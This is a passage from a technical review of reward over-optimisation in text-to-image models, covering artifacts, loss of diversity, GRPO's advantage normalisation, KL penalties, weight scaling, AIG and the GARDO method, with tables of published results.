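| Perc-EC, weight 0.10 | DINO features | 0.233 | 6.195 | 1.327 | 13.23 | 30.41 |

Clip-Higher barely increased variety, as the theory predicts. In a language model, raising the upper clipping limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further, which spreads out the distribution. It can't widen the distribution at each step of a flow model, because the noise schedule fixes that width.

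The ordinary entropy bonus is harder to explain. Its target is a constant, yet it raised the DINO Vendi score from 16.91 to 20.02 and lowered the aesthetic score from 6.305 to 5.965. Noise may explain this. For a single sample, minus the log-probability is $\|\xi\|^2/2$ plus a constant, so the bonus depends on the size of the random draw. Adding a random number to the training signal would slow learning, and the model would therefore lose less variety. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov have a similar problem because, in a flow model, they select steps partly by the size of the noise. The scores have no error ranges, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

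Applying the same methods to perceptual entropy helped more clearly. KL-Cov kept its PickScore of 0.243, while its DINO Vendi score rose from 17.22 to 23.82 and its ImageReward also improved. That training run did not use DINO, so the improvement isn't confined to the features the method used.

Perc-EC with a weight of 0.05 looks like the best compromise. It kept about 80% of Flow-GRPO's gain in PickScore and scored higher than Flow-GRPO on all five held-out quality measures. Its DINO Vendi score was nearly back to that of untrained FLUX, although its CLIP Vendi score recovered only a little more than half of the loss. Perc-EC adds 1% to the time per training step with PickScore's encoder and 3% with DINO.

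At a weight of 0.10, nearly all the variety returned, but quality fell. With PickScore features, the model kept about half of the gain in PickScore, and four of the five held-out scores fell below Flow-GRPO's. With DINO features, it kept about 40% of the gain and ended with a PickScore of 0.233, the same as Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, which allows a fairer comparison between the two. Perc-EC had a modestly higher aesthetic score, ImageReward and CLIP Vendi score. Tan and colleagues tried three weights for their own methods but list a single setting for each alternative, so tuning the alternatives better might close the gap.

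The Vendi score for 30 images should lie between 1 and 30, but the table includes a value of 30.41, and the paper gives Flow-GRPO 0.85 with PickScore features. Pooling images from several prompts could explain the high value, but not the low one. The scores have probably been rescaled, so they are safer to read as rankings within the table than as counts of distinct images.

The paper's headline "overall" score, 0.734 for Perc-EC against 0.366 for Flow-GRPO, is harder to interpret. The score averages quality and diversity with equal weight, after rescaling every metric so that the worst method in the table gets 0 and the best gets 1. Untrained FLUX gets 0.376, slightly more than Flow-GRPO, because its diversity offsets having the worst quality in the table. The score also depends on which other models are in the table. In the main comparison, Perc-EC with PickScore features scores 0.734 at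 a weight of 0.05 and 0.713 at 0.10. In a second table, which adds models such as SDXL and Qwen-Image, the same two models score 0.689 and 0.702, reversing their order.

Human judgements avoid these scaling problems. In the study where volunteers found Perc-EC's images more varied than Flow-GRPO's, they also preferred Perc-EC's sets overall in 64% of judgements and Flow-GRPO's in 16%. They didn't see images from Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, which also kept most of its variety.

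## How over-optimising a reward produces artifacts

Artifacts such as warped limbs and garish colours appear when the reward overrates some images and training makes those images more common. Mode collapse can happen even with a perfect reward, because a model gets the highest average reward by producing only the best image. Since the two problems have different causes, keeping a model's images varied doesn't guarantee that they look right.

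### From scoring error to training target

A reward model such as HPS learns from a limited set of human choices between images, and its scores are a fair guide to quality for similar images. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how a high score usually goes with real quality early in online training, but strong optimisation then pushes the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. The scores of these outputs depend mainly on superficial features that used to accompany quality.

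A short calculation shows why training seeks out these errors. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy and $E=\tilde R-R$ the amount by which the proxy overrates an image. Averages add up, so

$$\nabla J(\pi,\tilde R)=\nabla J(\pi,R)+\nabla J(\pi,E).$$

Each update therefore pushes the model towards both better images and overrated ones, and the algorithm can't separate the two. At the start there is usually a lot to improve, so the push towards better images dominates. As the easy improvements run out, more of the remaining gain in the proxy reward has to come from overrating. If the overrated images are also worse, quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

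Suppose a reward model correctly gives a portrait a 7. An over-sharpened version deserves a 6, but the reward model gives it a 7.5 because it learned from few such images. Training makes the over-sharpened version more likely. The next round samples variations on it, which are even less like the images people rated.

Scoring errors can mislead training even when they don't favour any particular kind of image, because the top score in a group is partly luck. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Then on average $1/(1+0.25)=80\%$ of a high-scoring image's lead over the mean score comes from better quality. If the error's standard deviation grows to 2 on unfamiliar images, that share falls to $1/(1+4)=20\%$.

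Wang, Tian and colleagues also point to compression. A single number can't capture everything people care about, so images that differ in important ways can get the same score. For example, an object detector may give the same score to an intact chair and one with a twisted leg. Although this reward doesn't favour the twisted leg, it won't correct one that appears as a side effect of some other change.

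### One model trained on four rewards

Hong and colleagues studied these effects in Janus-Pro-1B, an autoregressive model. They trained it with four different rewards: HPS; the object detector Grounding DINO; a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS and Grounding DINO together. They tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps, but plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards.

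| Training reward | Effect on the scores | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and aesthetic score rose; object and prompt-matching scores fell | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colour |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score rose; HPS, aesthetic score and DeQA fell | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Prompt-matching model | Its own score rose; HPS, aesthetic score and DeQA fell | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
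| HPS + Grounding DINO | Steadier, moderate gains | Colour still over-saturated |

PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of prompt-matching) showed no consistent rise in any run.

The typical images fit what each reward measures. HPS reflects people's taste for attractive pictures, and strong colour is an easy way to make a picture look attractive. A detector probably finds one large object against a plain background more easily than a half-hidden object in a busy street, and its score doesn't depend on the rest of the scene. The warped objects and duplicated limbs, however, appeared under all four rewards. Combining two rewards didn't remove them, as one would expect if neither penalises these defects.

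Hong and colleagues also tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require background knowledge. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. They repeated the experiment with the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

| Training reward | 1B: consistency | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetic | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetic |
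|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

On the 1B model, every reward improved every score, including realism. WISE therefore shows no reward hacking on this model under the strict definition, which compares the trained model with its reference model. The base model's images may have been poor enough that training improved them overall despite the artifacts, or GPT-4o may have failed to detect the artifacts. Scores on EvalAlign, which checks whether an image's content is plausible, hardly changed. Hong and colleagues report a fall from 0.764 to 0.757 after training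 on HPS and a rise to 0.783 after training on Grounding DINO.

The evidence is clearer for the 7B model, where training on HPS raised the aesthetic score by 18% but lowered realism by 13% and consistency by 4%. A model that already produces good images has less room for real improvement, so it may become over-optimised sooner. But two of the four rewards improved the 7B model's realism, so the choice of reward also mattered.

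### Damaged images with good scores

The paired test described earlier helps explain why the artifacts persist. Each of its 202 pairs contains a clean image and one with artifacts. The table gives the counts behind six of the test's results.

| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tied | Damaged image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
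| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS's 53% is consistent with chance. The aesthetic predictor's 42% is about 2.4 standard deviations below an even split, so the predictor probably favours something that tends to occur with artifacts, such as a more elaborate style.

Grounding DINO mostly failed to tell the images apart, giving both the same score in 71% of the pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher 78% of the time. In a GRPO group where every image contains the right objects, a detector like this does not reward the intact ones more.

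One example compares a clean image with a damaged one for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the damaged one 0.290. The prompt-matching model gave them 0.60 and 1.0, and Grounding DINO gave both 0.9. If both images were in one training group, two of these rewards would favour the damaged image and the third would favour neither.

These results better explain why training fails to remove artifacts than why it would add them. Hong and colleagues also tracked ArtifactReward, a score they built to detect artifacts, and found that it didn't rise meaningfully when training on any existing reward. So the images didn't become cleaner, but this doesn't show that training added artifacts. The evidence that it does comes mostly from looking at the images.

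### What different rewards do to a picture

The earliest examples used rewards that were easy to understand. In 2023, Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion to produce images with either small or large JPEG files. The model trained for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. The model trained for large files added fine noise and sharp edges, which are hard to compress. File size was the only objective, so both models did what the reward specified. The same behaviour would be reward hacking if the developer also wanted the images to look good.

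Black and colleagues suggested two explanations for the cartoon-like images they got from a prompt-matching reward. Pictures of animals doing human activities are probably more often cartoons in the original training data, so an image that more closely matches a prompt such as "a dolphin riding a bicycle" might naturally be a cartoon. Alternatively, the vision-language model that described the images for the reward might recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation involves an error in the reward, so a change of style alone doesn't prove reward hacking.

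Clark and colleagues optimised the large-file reward further with DRaFT and got heavily textured images that had lost much of their content, including an octopus with more than eight arms. They also generated images from prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded those that an image classifier labelled as cats. The classifier relies heavily on texture, so training gave the animals cat-like textures but left their shapes roughly unchanged.

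Preference rewards also produce recognisable artifacts. When Clark and colleagues trained with HPSv2, their images became more colourful and less photorealistic. A model trained on a mixture of preference rewards sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. *Pref-GRPO* also reports over-saturation with HPSv2, and with UnifiedReward it reports that images gradually became unnaturally dark as the score kept rising. DanceGRPO's "oily" pictures came from HPS as well. The HPS results involve different generators and training methods, so the vivid, glossy look probably comes from the reward itself.

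*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to describe images from training runs that had broken down. Optimising for HPS produced over-saturated colour, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes. Optimising for CLIP's text-match score produced pixelated textures and blurred detail. With two newer reward models, HP led to damaged edges and ICT to flat, overly smooth images. ICT's artifacts were the mildest.

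Rule-based rewards have a different weakness, because they ignore nearly everything in the picture. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that hacking is typically more severe with them than with preference rewards, and that backgrounds become simpler or disappear. A text-recognition reward also scores only part of the image, the lettering, so blur and noise elsewhere don't lower the reward, and a small improvement in legibility can raise it however much the rest of the image degrades.

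### How GRPO magnifies small differences

GRPO's advantage calculation can make a small scoring error much more influential. Suppose a reward model gives three nearly identical images scores of 0.699, 0.700 and 0.701. Their mean is 0.700 and their standard deviation is about 0.000816, so the best image has an advantage of

$$\frac{0.701-0.700}{0.000816}\approx 1.22,$$

and the other two have advantages of 0 and −1.22, the same as for scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Unless all the scores are equal, the squared advantages in any group add up to the number of images. A group with trivial differences therefore has as much weight in training as one with a clear winner.

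Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores, $\sigma_r$, magnifies the differences between them more when the scores are closer together. Pref-GRPO calls this "illusory advantage" and shows that, without clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient contains the factor $1/\sigma_r$.

But magnified random noise is not enough to produce a consistent style. If the reward's errors favour a darker image in one group and a brighter one in the next, they largely cancel out over thousands of groups. The noise makes training less stable, but the images don't drift in any particular direction. A small consistent bias adds up across groups. If a reward model always scores a slightly more saturated copy of the same picture 0.001 higher, then saturation determines the entire advantage in a group of near-copies.

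Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also links mode collapse to reward hacking. As a model loses variety, the images in a group become more alike and differ less in quality. The reward model's biases then account for more of the remaining spread in rewards, and the division scales that spread back up to full-sized advantages. Without the division, the updates would shrink as the images became more alike.

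The illusory advantage can't be the only root cause of reward hacking, because DRaFT's images also collapsed, even though it doesn't compare images in groups or divide by the standard deviation of their scores. Pref-GRPO itself argues that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only slow training, because the model would still be maximising an unreliable score. It therefore replaces the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons.

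### Is the denoising process to blame?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offered an earlier explanation in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They argued that scoring only the finished image ignores the many denoising steps that produced it. They called this a mismatch with the model's "temporal inductive bias", its built-in tendency to construct an image in stages, and suggested that it encourages overfitting to the final score.

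Their method, TDPO, trains a small extra network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a half-finished image. Each step's learning signal is then

$$\mathcal T(x_t,c)=R(x_0,c)-\mathcal R_\phi(x_t,c),$$

the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. A step gets credit when the result is better than the critic expected at that point. In their experiments, Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained this way scored better on held-out rewards than models trained with DDPO or AlignProp, a method similar to DRaFT.

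The result doesn't confirm the proposed cause, though. The prediction depends only on the current latent and the prompt, not on the next latent that the sampler draws, so at the start of an update, subtracting the prediction leaves the average gradient unchanged and mainly affects its noise. TDPO therefore still maximises the reward of the finished image, and steadier updates could explain its advantage.

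Zhang and colleagues found a second possible cause in the critic. Networks in reinforcement learning can overfit to their earliest experience, a problem known as primacy bias. Zhang and colleagues periodically reset some of the critic's neurons to random starting values. Resetting the active neurons reduced over-optimisation, while resetting the dormant ones, which had no measurable activity, made it worse. They suggest that dormant neurons act as regularisation. Most recent work uses GRPO, which has no critic, so this can't explain the reward hacking seen there.

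*Explore or Converge?* (2026) says the fundamental cause of hacking is that one reward is spread over all the denoising steps. Hong and colleagues' results are evidence against a cause specific to denoising, because Janus-Pro generates images token by token and also produced the artifacts. GRPO does spread one reward over all of an image's tokens, so crude credit assignment could contribute in both kinds of model, but improving it can't correct a reward that scores the wrong image higher.

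### Do reward gradients lead to hacking sooner?

DRaFT, ReFL and AlignProp use the reward network's gradient, which shows exactly how to change an image to raise its score. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), cited by Hong and colleagues, hypothesised that this makes these methods more prone to reward hacking than policy-gradient methods like DDPO and GRPO.

There is a plausible mechanism. Researchers have long known that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can completely change a classifier's answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward gradients produce the same kind of change, raising the score without improving the picture. They measure how vulnerable a reward is by its sharpness,

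$$S=\mathbb E\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big],$$

which is how far the score can fall when an image $x$ changes by less than a small distance $\rho$. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT, they found that higher sharpness went with lower held-out scores. The correlation was −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward.

Those correlations were measured during training, so sharpness and held-out scores might both change over time without one affecting the other. Changing the sharpness directly is a better test. When Kim and Sim trained on a flattened version of the reward, which gives each image roughly the lowest score in its neighbourhood, the held-out scores improved along with HPS. That supports their explanation, at least for methods that use reward gradients.

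A policy gradient is much less likely to find such a direction quickly. Stable Diffusion 1.4's latent for a standard image contains 16,384 numbers, and a random change to them typically moves only $1/\sqrt{16{,}384}=1/128$ of its length along any one chosen direction. The method also averages scores over the noise in its samples, so a very narrow peak in the reward has little effect. With enough samples, the method can still move towards any broad region that the reward overrates.

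DRaFT raised the aesthetic score much faster than DDPO, so it also took far less training to reach the point where optimisation damages the images. A fairer comparison stops both methods at the same reward. Zhang and colleagues compared images from AlignProp and DDPO, a policy-gradient method, at aesthetic scores of about 7, and both sets were saturated in style, background and sunlight.

Running DDPO with 100 gradient updates per round of images instead of 2 raised the reward faster but made over-optimisation worse, as measured by plotting held-out scores against the training reward. Neither version used the reward's gradient, so over-optimisation also depends on how many updates a method makes per round.

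Reward gradients therefore lead to hacking in less training time. It is less certain whether they do more damage for the same gain in reward, because the direct comparison rests on a few sets of pictures from one older model. GRPO clearly leads to hacking too, given the artifacts in Hong and colleagues' runs and the dark images in Pref-GRPO.

### Prompts with different ceilings

Ba and colleagues propose another cause, which is that images for some prompts can score higher without artifacts than images for others. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the score ranges clearly differed between prompts. With invented figures for illustration, a plain white mug might score at most 0.27 without extra decoration, while fireworks over a harbour might reach 0.33. Once the mug scores 0.27, the model can raise the score further only by adding something that doesn't belong.

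Their formal definition captures this. An image counts as hacked if at least one reward exceeds the highest value that any acceptable image for that prompt can reach, while people would rate the image below the worst acceptable one. Ba and colleagues blame a common form of the training loss,

$$\mathcal L(x)=C-\sum_k w_kR^k(x),$$

where $R^k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights and $C$ a single target for all prompts. They argue that when $C$ is above a prompt's ceiling, training pushes the image past what is honestly achievable.

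The constant $C$ can't have that effect in this formula because it disappears when the loss is differentiated, so the updates are identical whether $C$ is 1 or 1,000. It would matter with a squared loss such as $(C-R)^2$, whose gradient shrinks as the reward approaches $C$. The useful part of the argument is that the usual objective has no stopping point, and neither does GRPO. GRPO compares images only within a prompt, so differences between prompts' reward ceilings don't bias it directly, but it keeps rewarding the top image after a prompt has reached its ceiling. By then the scores are probably close together, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences.

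Ba and colleagues also argue that weak reward models are easier to hack. They measured how often four models agreed with human preferences: 60% for CLIP, 73% for HPS, and 88% for both ICT and HP. They then used reward gradients to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on all four, while a vision-language model inspected the images every 100 steps. At step 200 it detected the kind of damage associated with HPS, so they removed HPS and returned to an earlier checkpoint. At step 600 the kind associated with CLIP appeared, and they removed CLIP. Training on ICT and HP then remained stable up to step 800.

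The two weaker models failed first, but HPS failed long before CLIP despite being more accurate. Accuracy on ordinary image pairs is therefore an imperfect predictor of how well a reward withstands training. One of the two datasets used to measure accuracy comes from the same research group as ICT and HP, so it may have favoured them. The group had already collected images showing breakdowns with both ICT and HP, so these rewards can fail too.

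The gains from training on a single reward can be narrow. After training on HPS alone, 88% of images scored higher on HPS than the base model's, but only 42% scored higher on HP and 37% on CLIP, and 8% improved on all four rewards. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone, the scores barely moved for 100 steps. By step 400, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%, which a developer tracking only CLIP and ICT would have missed.

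## Limiting how far training moves the model

Keeping a generator close to the original model limits its drift towards images that score higher than they should. It also helps preserve variety, because the original model usually generates many different images for a prompt. But it limits how much the generator can learn from the reward.

### The penalty at a single step

The usual limit is the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues write it for a flow step of size $h$ in terms of the velocities that the policy and the reference model predict:

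$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac h2\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\right)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

This penalty is the squared difference between two velocity predictions, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the noise schedule. Diffusion models have the same kind of penalty, but it uses predicted noise instead of velocity.

With Flow-GRPO's schedule, $\sigma_t=0.7\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, the factor is about $1.6\,h\,(1-t)/t$. It is $0.18h$ at $t=0.9$, when the latent is still mostly noise, and $14h$ at $t=0.1$, when the image is nearly finished. The penalty for the same change in velocity is therefore 81 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. Jena and colleagues find that early steps determine which mode appears and later ones add fine detail, so the standard penalty is weakest when the composition takes shape. DiverseGRPO reverses this by concentrating its penalty on the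 early steps.

The penalty requires an extra pass through the network at every training step to get the reference model's prediction. Slower learning is usually the bigger drawback, because the penalty pulls the policy back harder the further it moves from the reference model, until it cancels most of the push from the reward.

Developers also have to choose the penalty's weight before training. In tests of PRDP, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict the difference in reward between two of its own images, a weight of 10 led to less over-optimisation than a weight of 0.1. But a weight that works well for one model can be a bad choice for another. Jena and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 50 with DRaFT, which trains on the reward's gradient. SDXL produced its best images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each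 run took 32 GPU-hours, so testing all eight weights for one model and reward took 256 GPU-hours.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. They measured the reward on test prompts for each task and the other scores on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Reward on test prompts | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
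|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | no | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text recognition | no | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text recognition | yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
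| PickScore | yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

With the two rule-based rewards, training without a penalty lowered every quality score, which is clear reward hacking. The penalty prevented nearly all of this damage and lowered the reward by at most one point.

With PickScore as the reward, image quality rose with or without the KL penalty, but without it the images collapsed into a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty seems to have kept the images varied, but Liu and colleagues show this only through examples and give no diversity score. It also preserved 94% of the gain in PickScore. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on FLUX, a KL penalty also preserved most of the variety but only about 40% of the gain. The base model, the strength of the penalty and the length of training could all contribute to the difference between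 the two results.

Liu and colleagues report that matching the reward of the unpenalised run took longer, and that some prompts still showed reward hacking.

### Stopping early or shrinking the update

Stopping training early is simpler than adding a KL penalty and requires no reference model. In the idealised mathematics of reweighting, both lead to the same distribution. But Liu and colleagues found that they behave differently in practice, since the model trained with the penalty eventually reached the full reward without losing image quality.

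A likely reason is that real training also changes things the reward doesn't measure. A network that learns to draw legible letters may blur the background as a side effect, and a text-recognition reward won't correct this. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, so the changes most likely to remain are those that raise the reward enough to outweigh the penalty. Early stopping cuts short both the useful and the harmful changes.

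Clark and colleagues compared three precautions for DRaFT by training on HPSv2 and checking the result on PickScore. They tried early stopping, a KL penalty at the last denoising step, and scaling down the trained weights. DRaFT leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small addition $BA$ (a LoRA), so after training a developer can generate images with

$$W=W_0+\alpha BA,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

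Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original model, $\alpha=1$ gives the fully trained one, and values between them blend the two smoothly. Clark and colleagues found that this scaling worked best. Trying another $\alpha$ also takes no further training, whereas each KL weight requires training a new model.

Jena and colleagues show that scaling the addition acts like a penalty on changes to the weights. If the training loss is shaped like a bowl around the trained weights, the best weights under a penalty of strength $\kappa$ keep a fraction $\alpha=1/(1+\kappa)$ of the addition, so a penalty of strength 1 halves it. If the reward is still rising, training hasn't reached the bottom of the bowl, so this is only a rough guide for over-optimised models.

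Scaling doesn't do better than a KL penalty for every reward. Jena and colleagues measured how much diversity a model keeps at a given level of reward. Scaling tended to do better for models trained on PickScore, but the penalty seemed to do better for models trained on HPSv2, the reward Clark and colleagues used. Clark and colleagues measured transfer to another reward instead of diversity, which could explain why the rankings differ.

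### Letting the original model start the picture

Jena and colleagues object that a KL penalty and weight scaling both restrain every step alike, although variety depends mostly on the early ones. Their alternative, annealed importance guidance (AIG), leaves training alone and mixes the predictions of the original and trained models during generation:

$$f_{\text{AIG}}(x_t,t)=\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)f_\theta(x_t,t).$$

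The weight $\gamma$ on the original model's prediction is 1 at pure noise and falls to 0 at the finished image. If it falls evenly, the original model contributes 80% of the prediction when generation is 20% complete, and 20% when it is 80% complete. The original model therefore largely determines the composition, and the trained model improves the finer details. Users can adjust $\gamma$ without retraining, but most steps require predictions from both models, which nearly doubles the computation per image.

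They tested AIG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each trained with DRaFT on PickScore and on HPSv2. AIG gave more diversity for a given reward than weight scaling or a KL penalty, though the margin was smaller for the models trained on HPSv2. In a user study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images from AIG and plain DRaFT. They preferred AIG for both diversity and quality, and saw no loss in how well the images matched the prompts. The user study didn't include a model trained with a KL penalty.

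The KL penalty in these experiments was also weaker than it could have been. Jena and colleagues backpropagated both the reward and the penalty through only the last sampling step, because this gave the most stable training and high rewards. The penalty therefore restrained earlier steps only indirectly, through the shared weights, so the experiments don't show how AIG compares with a penalty on every sampling step.

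AIG also assumes that every composition the original model starts has a high-reward version nearby. Jena and colleagues consider this reasonable for changes of style but not for object counts or positions. If the original model has already laid out three giraffes, a trained model that takes over late can't easily add a fourth. Clark and colleagues' experiments point to a similar limit. In 50-step generation, switching to DRaFT's trained weights late changed the images substantially only if the weights were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. Using the weights early in generation also mattered.

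### How GARDO chooses what to penalise

He et al. argue that an ordinary KL penalty is unnecessary for images whose scores are trustworthy. Their method, GARDO (gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization), makes four changes to GRPO.

**A selective penalty.** GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose proxy reward seems unusually high compared with the scores of two helper models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The three scores have different scales, so it first converts each into a win rate $w$, the share of the batch that the image outscores. An image's uncertainty is its win rate on the proxy minus its average win rate on the helpers. Here are three made-up images from a run with the text-recognition reward.

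| Image | Text reward | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp storefront, correct sign | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.15 |
| Blurred storefront, correct sign | 90% | 10% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Attractive storefront, misspelt sign | 20% | 90% | 80% | −0.65 |

GARDO starts by penalising the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty, or two or three in a group of 24. This share rises by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty is higher than in any of the previous 20 epochs, and falls by a tenth when the average is lower than in any of them. In practice, the share stayed near 10%.

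The gate can detect only flaws that lower the helpers' scores, and in Hong and colleagues' paired test both helpers often scored the damaged image higher. The penalty might therefore not apply to images with warped limbs. The blurred storefront also keeps its positive advantage, so the reward still pushes the model towards it, against the penalty.

**A moving reference.** GARDO replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the measured divergence between them exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 gradient steps if that hasn't happened. A run of 2,000 steps therefore includes about 20 replacements or more. Right after each replacement the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model moves without limiting its total distance from the original model.

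TDPO-R, the version of Zhang and colleagues' TDPO with periodic resets, also uses them, but to reset active neurons in the critic. It reduced over-optimisation without directly limiting how far the generator can move.

**A bonus for unusual images.** For each image, GARDO measures the distance $d_i$ to its nearest neighbour in the group, using cosine distance between DINOv3 features. It multiplies positive advantages by this distance and leaves negative ones unchanged:

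$$A_i^{\text{shaped}}=\begin{cases}A_i\,d_i & \text{if } A_i>0,\\ A_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose two images both have an advantage of 1.2, but one is a near-copy of another image ($d=0.05$) and the other is more distinct ($d=0.20$). Multiplying each advantage by $d$ gives 0.06 and 0.24, so the more distinct image counts four times as much. This avoids having to balance a separate diversity bonus against the reward, and a bad image can't gain by being unusual.

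As written, the formula shrinks the advantages of diverse images, because these distances are usually well below 1, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying them. An image with an advantage of −1.2 keeps its full weight, so the update mostly pushes the model away from bad images. That could slow the model's concentration on a few high-reward images even without any preference for unusual ones.

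**Removing the division by the standard deviation** leaves the advantage as the reward minus the group's average. Three near-identical images with scores of 0.699, 0.700 and 0.701 then have advantages of −0.001, 0 and 0.001 instead of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

In He and colleagues' small model with several high-reward clusters, the diversity term alone was enough to find all of them, including one to which the original model gave a tenth of the probability density it gave the others.

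### GARDO's results

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 images. The first table shows training on text recognition. "Plain" means GRPO with no KL penalty, and diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Text-recognition reward | Steps | Text (proxy) | GenEval | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
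| Base model | – | 0.58 | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Plain | 600 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Plain, no division | 600 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 4.88 | 22.05 | 0.68 | 28.0 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| KL penalty, no division | 600 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 5.08 | 22.45 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 600 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 5.03 | 22.41 | 0.87 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
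| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 5.07 | 22.41 | 0.92 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 5.02 | 22.31 | 0.87 | 28.7 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

The best evidence for GARDO is its result at 600 steps, when it had almost the same text accuracy as plain GRPO and its held-out scores were still at or above the base model's. By 1,400 steps, text accuracy had risen further, but diversity and every other score except CLIP had fallen slightly. One would expect such declines when the reference model moves along with the policy.

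The second table shows training on GenEval for 2,000 steps.

| GenEval reward | GenEval (proxy) | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | HPSv3 | Text | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 0.58 | 21.84 |
| Plain | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 0.60 | 15.60 |
| Plain, no division | 0.94 | 4.91 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 28.5 | 6.91 | 0.61 | 15.91 |
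| KL penalty, no division | 0.81 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 0.64 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 22.10 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 0.63 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 0.68 | 24.95 |

Removing the division recovered only 13% of the HPSv3 score that plain GRPO lost on text recognition, and 6% of what it lost on GenEval. The illusory advantages to which Pref-GRPO attributes reward hacking therefore seem to cause only a small part of the drop.

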